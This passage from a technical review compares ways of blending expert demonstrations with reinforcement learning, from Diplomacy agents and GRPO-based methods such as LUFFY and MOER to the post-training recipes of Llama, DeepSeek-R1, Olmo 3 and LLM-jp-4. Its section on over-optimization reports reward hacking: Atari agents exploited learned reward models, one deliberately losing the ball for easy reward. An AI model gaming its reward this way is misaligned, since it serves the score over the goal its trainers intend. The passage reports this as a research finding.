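The second reason doesn't hold in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but can hardly win without cooperating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied a version in which players can communicate only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned this game purely from self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

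Their own agent, Diplodocus, also learned from self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human play. Each simulated player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\tau_i$ is a model trained to imitate human games. This is the RLHF objective with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and the anchor $\tau_i$ stays fixed throughout training.

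When planning a move, Diplodocus models the players as having values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it plays with the lowest value itself. Suppose one move's expected share of the final score is one percentage point higher than another's. At $\lambda=0.1$, a player's odds of choosing the better move over the other are $e^{0.1}$ times those of people, or about 10% higher. At $\lambda=0.0001$, the factor is $e^{100}$, so the player almost always chooses the better move. The anchor therefore affects Diplodocus's predictions of other players' moves much more than it limits Diplodocus's own play.

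The table gives average scores against a mixed population of agents and in a tournament with 62 people, where each agent played 50 games. An equal share would be about 14%.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score against agents | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout, very weak for some players | 29% | 26% |
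| BRBot | Learns to beat an imitator of human play | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The tournament scores have standard errors of about four points, so they don't prove that it was better than BRBot or the best human players. The results against other agents are more precise. Starting from human games, as DNVI did, added only two points compared with using none, while the lasting penalty added another 13. DNVI became worse at predicting human moves as it trained, whereas Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them well.

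The reason to keep the anchor in Diplomacy is that self-play measures the agent's score against copies of itself, but the agent will have to play with people. The reward isn't faulty, since the scoring is exact. Human games show how people behave, and an agent still needs this information after it has become the stronger player.

### Scoring a group of answers

Most recent work on fading demonstrations in language models uses verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of $N$ answers to the same problem, and an automatic check gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the standard algorithm, then measures each answer against the group's average:

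$$A_i=R_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(R_i-R_j)$$

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation. The number $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The right-hand side shows that the signal is comparative, since an answer's advantage is the average difference between its reward and those of all the answers in the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Adding the same constant to every reward for a problem doesn't change the advantages, just as it doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model.

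If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens more than 99% of the time for a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts. Expert solutions are one way to get a right answer into the group. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making useful behaviour reachable, which outside examples can do, and improving behaviour the model already reaches, which reinforcement learning often does.

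### Whole solutions in the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the eight answers with an expert's solution. The researchers took the expert solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose own training began with a small set of starter examples, and kept only the solutions with the right final answer.

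This makes the guidance fade without a schedule. If $k$ of the model's own seven answers are right, the expert solution has an advantage of $(7-k)/8$. The advantage is 0.875 when the model fails every time, 0.375 when it succeeds four times and zero when it always succeeds. Each of the model's right answers has the same advantage as the expert solution, so when four are right, the expert solution contributes only a fifth of the total positive advantage. The fading also happens separately for each problem, so the model can keep learning from the expert on hard problems after it has stopped doing so on easy ones.

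The model can also fail to learn the parts of a demonstration that it would rarely write itself. The standard correction for text from another source divides the model's probability for each token by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 for convenience, which makes the update for a token proportional to the model's own probability $p$. A token with $p=0.01$ gets only 1% of the update that SFT would give it. The model quickly reinforced the parts of each solution that it already found likely, neglected the unfamiliar parts, and lost variety in its answers.

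Their remedy replaces $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the push from $p$ to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$. A token with a probability of 1% now gets about 8% of the SFT push instead of 1%, and one with a probability of 90% gets 9% instead of 90%. Learning therefore shifts towards tokens to which the model still assigns a low probability.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 6.4 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with LUFFY than with earlier reinforcement learning methods. LUFFY also worked for training Llama 3.1-8B on difficult problems, whereas reinforcement learning alone worked only on simplified ones.

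### Openings that the model completes

Prefix-RFT, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses part of an expert solution as a hint. The model receives the solution's opening, cut off at a random point, and writes the rest. It then learns to imitate only the 20% of the expert's tokens where it is most uncertain.

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the opening on a fixed schedule. The opening contains all of the expert's reasoning for the first 50 training steps, and only the first 10% by the end of training. If the model's completion leads to a wrong answer, the full expert solution replaces it. The model learns to imitate both the opening and the successful completion through a softened SFT loss, and it learns from its unaided answers through ordinary GRPO.

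They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same mathematics problems. The right-hand column covers three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| RL with a constant SFT term | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 44.3 | 55.9 |
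| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

LUFFY's lead over reinforcement learning is 2.9 points here, less than half the gain that Yan and colleagues reported over earlier methods. SFT followed by RL did almost as well as LUFFY and MOER in mathematics, but it scored 12.5 points lower than RL alone on general reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to overfitting during SFT. The advantage of blending the signals over using them in sequence was therefore mostly outside mathematics.

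Adding a constant SFT term to reinforcement learning gave worse results than using either alone. Pang and colleagues improved DPO by adding such a term, but their model mostly imitated its own solutions, while the model here imitated long solutions in another model's style.

Fading itself helped only slightly. When Zhong and colleagues kept MOER's loss but always supplied the full expert solution, the model scored 48.6 in mathematics and 58.3 in general reasoning, about half a point less on each than with fading. When they shortened the opening of the solution without the fallback to the full one, the mathematics score fell to 46.2, and training collapsed as the completions stopped reaching right answers.

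The fallback also keeps guidance on problems that the model can't finish, as in LUFFY, even after the schedule has shortened the opening. If the opening is down to 10% but 40% of completions fail, the average share of expert reasoning is still $0.6\times10\%+40\%=46\%$. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to control the balance, including fixed schedules, as in CHORD, and sending only the hardest problems to SFT, as in ReLIFT. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, ReLIFT scored 48.6 in mathematics and CHORD scored 45.2. This fits the idea that guidance should depend on the model's success, although the two methods differ in other ways.

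The developers of one of the competing methods ran these comparisons. When they ran TRAPO, another published method, its mathematics average collapsed to 2.0, so the settings may not have suited every rival. MOER's advantage varied with the model. It tied with LUFFY in mathematics on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B it scored 63.8 in general reasoning against LUFFY's 21.5, because LUFFY almost completely failed two of the three benchmarks.

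### Using demonstrations without imitating them

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, also give the model openings to complete, but their method, PrefixRL, trains the model only on what it writes after them. Training also includes the original problems without openings.

Suppose a solution needs ten key steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If it is given the first eight steps, it succeeds 9% of the time, and a group of eight attempts has a 53% chance of including a right answer. Once the model gets each of the last two steps right 90% of the time, it can start from step seven and still succeed 7% of the time, so it can learn the solution backwards. Setlur and colleagues prove that in the worst case ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the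 solution's length, while a version of their method needs only polynomially many.

In the main experiments, a Llama-3.1-8B model answered hard problems repeatedly until it got each one right. PrefixRL then reached a given success rate on the training problems twice as fast as SFT on the same solutions followed by RL, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. Its final success rate on the original problems, without openings, was more than three times as high. SFT made the model's answers less varied, and the share of problems that the SFT-trained model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell after about 100 rounds of RL.

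Training only on problems with openings also improved performance on the same problems without them. The model often used a different strategy from the one in the opening, and could learn to reject that strategy if it was poor. An opening can therefore help the model reach a right answer without tying it to the demonstrator's approach, so there is less need to fade openings out.

In a similar example from robot control, *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared ways of using demonstrations in simulated tasks such as picking up and stacking cubes. Among methods that used demonstrations in a single way, the fastest learner drew half of every training batch from demonstrations throughout training. Methods that used them only to set the starting policy learned more slowly. The agent mostly treated the demonstrations as experience, meaning actions with known results and rewards,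 so it could learn from them that some other action was better. The demonstrations also came from an expert that had already mastered each task, so there was little reason to drop them.

### Strong guidance, then none

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) directly compared faded and constant guidance in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, on simulated tasks with a reward for progress. A penalty for departing from an SFT model stayed at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, fell to zero over the next 200,000 and stayed there for the remaining 700,000.

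| Training | Steps of RL | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| RL | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| RL, starting from SFT | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| RL with a faded penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| RL with a constant penalty | 1 million | 86% | 75% |
| RL with faded imitation of demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| RL | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

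With the faded penalty, the model matched the performance of reinforcement learning alone in half as many steps. Using the demonstrations only before reinforcement learning, by starting from the SFT model, was less effective, especially when a new scene required different movements.

The benefit of removing the penalty is less certain than the benefit of having one. Fading the penalty out scored seven points higher than keeping it constant in familiar scenes but only two points higher in unfamiliar ones, and the researchers ran each configuration only once or twice. With the same schedule, a penalty a sixth as strong scored 68% in familiar scenes and 52% in unfamiliar ones, well below reinforcement learning with no penalty. This could mean that weak guidance is worse than none, which would be odd, or that differences of this size can arise by chance.

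Some evidence favours keeping demonstrations throughout reinforcement learning. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch to solve reasoning puzzles. One version saw worked solutions in a separate stage before reinforcement learning. Another saw them mixed into the end of pre-training and throughout reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, the version with mixed-in solutions was more accurate and solved more of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. A program generated the worked solutions, so they were reliable. Reinforcement learning required the model to combine the demonstrated steps in new ways.

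### When the score can take over

Fading is safest when the learner can already succeed without help and the reward measures success correctly. Mathematics with automatically checked answers meets the second condition well. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from the expert or the model, so the expert is useful mainly for helping the model reach correct answers, and the model stops needing that help once it can reach them itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent still depended on the expert when the imitation term faded. In Diplomacy, the scoring was exact, but self-play scored the agent on games against copies of itself, which were the wrong opponents.

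When the reward is learned, fading out the demonstrations also removes a protection against over-optimization. Ibarz and colleagues observed over-optimization when they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed.

Such exploitation didn't persist when the researchers kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, since judges could mark each new loophole as bad. Fresh comparisons can therefore replace some of the protection that demonstrations give, provided the judges' preferences match the intended goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judges penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent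 could sometimes get more reward by losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

LUFFY, MOER and PrefixRL all relied on automatic checks, so their success is weak evidence about how fading demonstrations would work in open-ended chat, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. The closest evidence is the brief Atari test, where fading the imitation term under a learned reward helped in one game and hurt in two.

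## What developers' training reports show

OpenAI paid contractors to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT. Developers of large models have since switched to using models to write most demonstrations, but nearly every published recipe still begins post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Llama: from writing answers to choosing them

Meta started training its 2023 chat model on public sets of instructions and answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that results improved when Meta set aside millions of those examples and used far fewer written by paid annotators. Meta stopped collecting these written demonstrations at 27,540. The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with those of the model trained on the demonstrations, using 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, so Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them.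 It eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

The check was small and informal, and Meta gives no score for it. Quality varied a lot between annotation companies. The model had matched the demonstrations that Meta could buy in bulk, a lower standard than the best human writing.

Meta's explanation is that the quality of annotators' writing varies widely, and SFT teaches the model their worst answers along with their best. Meta expected annotators to be more consistent when comparing answers, but they were consistent mainly when the difference was large. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

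Much of what the model learned from these comparisons came through imitation. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on comparisons picks the best, and SFT trains the model on that answer as a demonstration. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model used only this method, and later training added PPO.

In 2024, Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of SFT and preference training. Models now wrote most of the demonstrations, including the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and people curated only a small share. Annotators mainly compared answers, but they could also edit the one they preferred. Meta ranked the edited version above the chosen response, and the chosen response above the rejected one, much as Jeon and colleagues had suggested treating edits.

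Training on a model's own output has an obvious limit, which Meta ran into with programming. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved when they trained on answers from a larger model. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from its own answers and sometimes got worse. This is what the SFT loss predicts for samples that nobody has selected:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

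On average, training on such samples has no effect on the model, and the noise in a finite set of them can make it worse. To address this, Meta generated about a million programming dialogues, ran the code to test each solution, sent any errors back to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction.

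Meta trained Llama 3 on preference data using DPO, with an added negative log-likelihood (NLL) term of weight 0.2 on the chosen response. Meta says this term preserves the desired formatting and keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss. The chosen and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

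With Llama 3's $\beta$ of 0.1, the term's upward push on a 200-token response at the start of training was 2% of DPO's if Meta averaged the term over tokens, and four times DPO's if Meta summed it. Meta explains why it added the term but doesn't report scores with and without it, so its adoption is weak evidence of how much it helps.

### DeepSeek: removing SFT and bringing it back

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested whether a model needs demonstrations to learn to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explores. DeepSeek therefore trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, straight after pre-training. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules rewarded correct answers in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common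 of several answers raised this to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

R1-Zero was trained without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it had already learned from human text during pre-training, so it could already produce some good answers. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer.

The resulting model was good at reasoning, but it mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it performed less well at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek brought imitation back at two stages of training.

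The first was a set of starter examples with readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's reasoning after filtering and correction by human annotators, but the exact mix is unknown. DeepSeek gives the number of examples as "thousands", while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it above 100,000.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) finds two reasons in DeepSeek's account for the starter examples: they made the reasoning readable, and R1 performed better than R1-Zero. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

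DeepSeek ran the second round of SFT after reinforcement learning. It sampled answers from the trained model and kept the correct ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 of these reasoning examples, plus about 200,000 examples of other tasks that DeepSeek added to improve writing and role-play. This round fits what Zhao and colleagues call *behavioural consolidation*, which is training that preserves useful behaviour from one stage to the next.

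DeepSeek's final stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to over-optimization.

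*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes R1's training as the same two steps performed twice: imitation to establish the form, then reinforcement learning to improve judgment. It reports the same order in the training of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

### Olmo 3: a recipe with some stages left out

These recipes changed many things at once, so their final scores can't show what each stage contributed. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports some tests of this for the Allen Institute for AI's open model. The institute first used SFT on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mostly by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then used DPO on 200,000 prompts, following the pairing method of Geng and colleagues, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for mathematics, code and instructions, and a model as judge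 for chat.

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first three rows come from a test that used a development version, and the other four come from a second test.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT (development version) | 70.3 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
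| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO and reinforcement learning each helped, and together they gained 4.0 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains. The second test used only one run of each version. Every version included SFT, so the test can't show what SFT contributed.

In the first test, copying Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the model's score by 5.8 points, although Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2, far above the model learning from it. This is surprising because SFT helped in experiments by Geng and colleagues when the model that wrote the responses was stronger than the one trained on them. The result suggests that a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether copying its responses will help. Olmo 3's developers suspect that Qwen3-32B's responses were worse than the ones their model had already learned from. One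 possible reason is that they had checked many of the earlier examples for correctness, but filtered Qwen3-32B's responses only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities.

Curci and colleagues used the same pair of Qwen3 models to train other students, and average scores changed by less than one point each time. The students and training prompts differed, so it isn't clear why the pair worked so much better for Olmo 3.

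Scores for the 32-billion-parameter model show that a later training stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. The developers first stopped reinforcement learning after 750 steps, then continued it to 2,300 steps for a version called Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
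| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The longer run greatly improved the skills that a program can check, but it erased the whole gain from DPO on chat, even though the reward included a judge of chat answers. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the loss on chat.

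### The recipes of 2026

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents two Japanese reasoning models in unusual detail. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote nearly all the demonstrations, in three versions with different amounts of reasoning. It also scored each response out of five on five criteria, and the developers kept only those with full marks on every criterion.

The developers had a licensed Japanese instruction set of 17,903 prompts with answers written by people. They kept the prompts but had gpt-oss-120b write new reasoning and new answers. They kept human-written final answers in two small sets, one on safety and one on the model and its developers, and added model-written reasoning to them. Even with the safety set repeated 16 times and the other five times, and with the added reasoning counted, the two sets made up only 0.2% of the SFT data.

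The developers then used DPO. LLM-jp-4 wrote four answers to each prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored them, and the best and worst became a pair if their scores differed enough. The developers also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model. Because gpt-oss-120b wrote and filtered the demonstrations and also judged the comparisons, the comparisons are unlikely to correct mistakes that gpt-oss-120b can't detect.

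The developers chose this teacher model partly for its licence. They ruled out proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama as sources of training data because those models' terms restrict, or might restrict, such use. A published recipe therefore does not always use the best teacher available.

LLM-jp-4 had no reinforcement learning stage. It scored below Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, but its larger version beat gpt-oss-20b in Japanese conversation. The missing stage may not explain the mathematics result, because the models also differ in their pre-training data and almost everything else.

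Two specialist models from 2026 were trained on small sets of demonstrations to prepare them for reinforcement learning. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model for operations research, which uses mathematics to plan deliveries, schedules and the like. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used only 1,410 verified examples and lasted 25 updates. Of these, 405 came from a group of problems on which the base model had scored zero, so reinforcement learning alone would have had little to reward.

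*Tmax* (2026) trained agents that use a computer's command line. Qwen 3.6 27B made eight attempts at each of about 2,200 tasks, and the researchers removed attempts with malformed tool commands. Only about half of the remaining 16,500 attempts succeeded. Failed attempts can still teach an agent the format, as Sun and colleagues found with search.

| Model | Who writes the demonstrations | Comparative signal |
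|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Annotators, then the model itself | Human comparisons, through a reward model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Mostly models, with some human curation | Human comparisons, through a reward model and DPO |
| R1-Zero (2025) | No SFT | Automatic checks on groups of answers |
| R1 (2025) | Mostly DeepSeek's own models, with human corrections | Automatic checks, then reward models |
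| Olmo 3 (2025) | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Stronger model over weaker, then checks and a model judge |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | gpt-oss-120b | Model-judged pairs, through DPO |

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues point out that developers of many leading models do not publish their full training process. This record therefore comes mostly from open models, which skews it in favour of imitation, because open developers can usually train their models to copy a stronger one. The developer of the strongest model cannot do this. The closest published case to that situation is Llama 3's largest model, which learned from its own programming answers only after tests had sorted them.

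### Where people still add something

Models overtook human demonstrators at different times, depending on the task and the people they are compared with. In 2023, Llama 2's SFT model handled everyday requests nearly as well as paid annotators. By early 2025, R1-Zero had passed the average competitor in competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that, for written reasoning, text paraphrased by a model can be better training data than handmade examples, even when the paraphrased text contains errors.

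In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that models usually equal or outperform the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also getting better at work that is hard to score. The comparison is less clear for poetry, because the model that experts outperformed in Cai and colleagues' study was small.

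These results compare the quality of finished work, which is not quite the same as its value for training. An expert who does worse than a model on average may still solve some problems that the model can't, and those solutions would be worth training it on. T-Rex-V2's developers used demonstrations this way when they included problems that their base model had failed.

People also supply information that a more capable model could not infer. For LLM-jp-4, volunteers answered questions about their own organisation, and the safety answers reflect decisions about how a model ought to respond. Meta used 1,000 examples tied to particular dates to teach Llama 2 that the right answer can depend on when someone asks.

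Much of the remaining human work goes into problems and reference answers. LLM-jp-4's developers wrote 2,243 mathematics problems to match the Japanese school curriculum, and gpt-oss-120b turned them into about 150,000. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a judge compared the model's answers to college exam questions with answers written by experts. The model could earn a high score without copying the experts' wording or style.

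### How practice compares with the experiments

Developers and experimenters agree most closely on the value of training a model to imitate its own best answers. Pang and colleagues improved mathematical performance this way, Meta used the method for both Llama models, and DeepSeek used it for R1's second round of SFT. Both groups also remove comparisons between similar responses. Meta discarded pairs with only a slight preference, and LLM-jp-4's developers required a gap in scores. Razin and colleagues found that similar filtering prevents harmful updates, although they measured similarity inside the model rather than by a judge's ratings.

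Developers have weakened the anchor to the reference model where automatic checks provide the reward. Olmo 3's developers dropped the KL penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero with a weight of only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the anchor moved with the model. For rewards learned from preferences, DeepSeek relied on a short training run. This is a reasonable substitute for a KL penalty, because Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early.

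These recipes omit two ideas from the experiments: inferring a reward by ranking demonstrations above the model's answers, and gradually phasing out demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Developers run the stages one after another and sometimes repeat them. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, the model lost some breadth when it was trained in that sequence.

Olmo 3's developers saw a similar loss of breadth during reinforcement learning. When they trained only on checkable instructions, chat scores fell as instruction scores rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by a judge, kept chat scores high and produced similar instruction scores.
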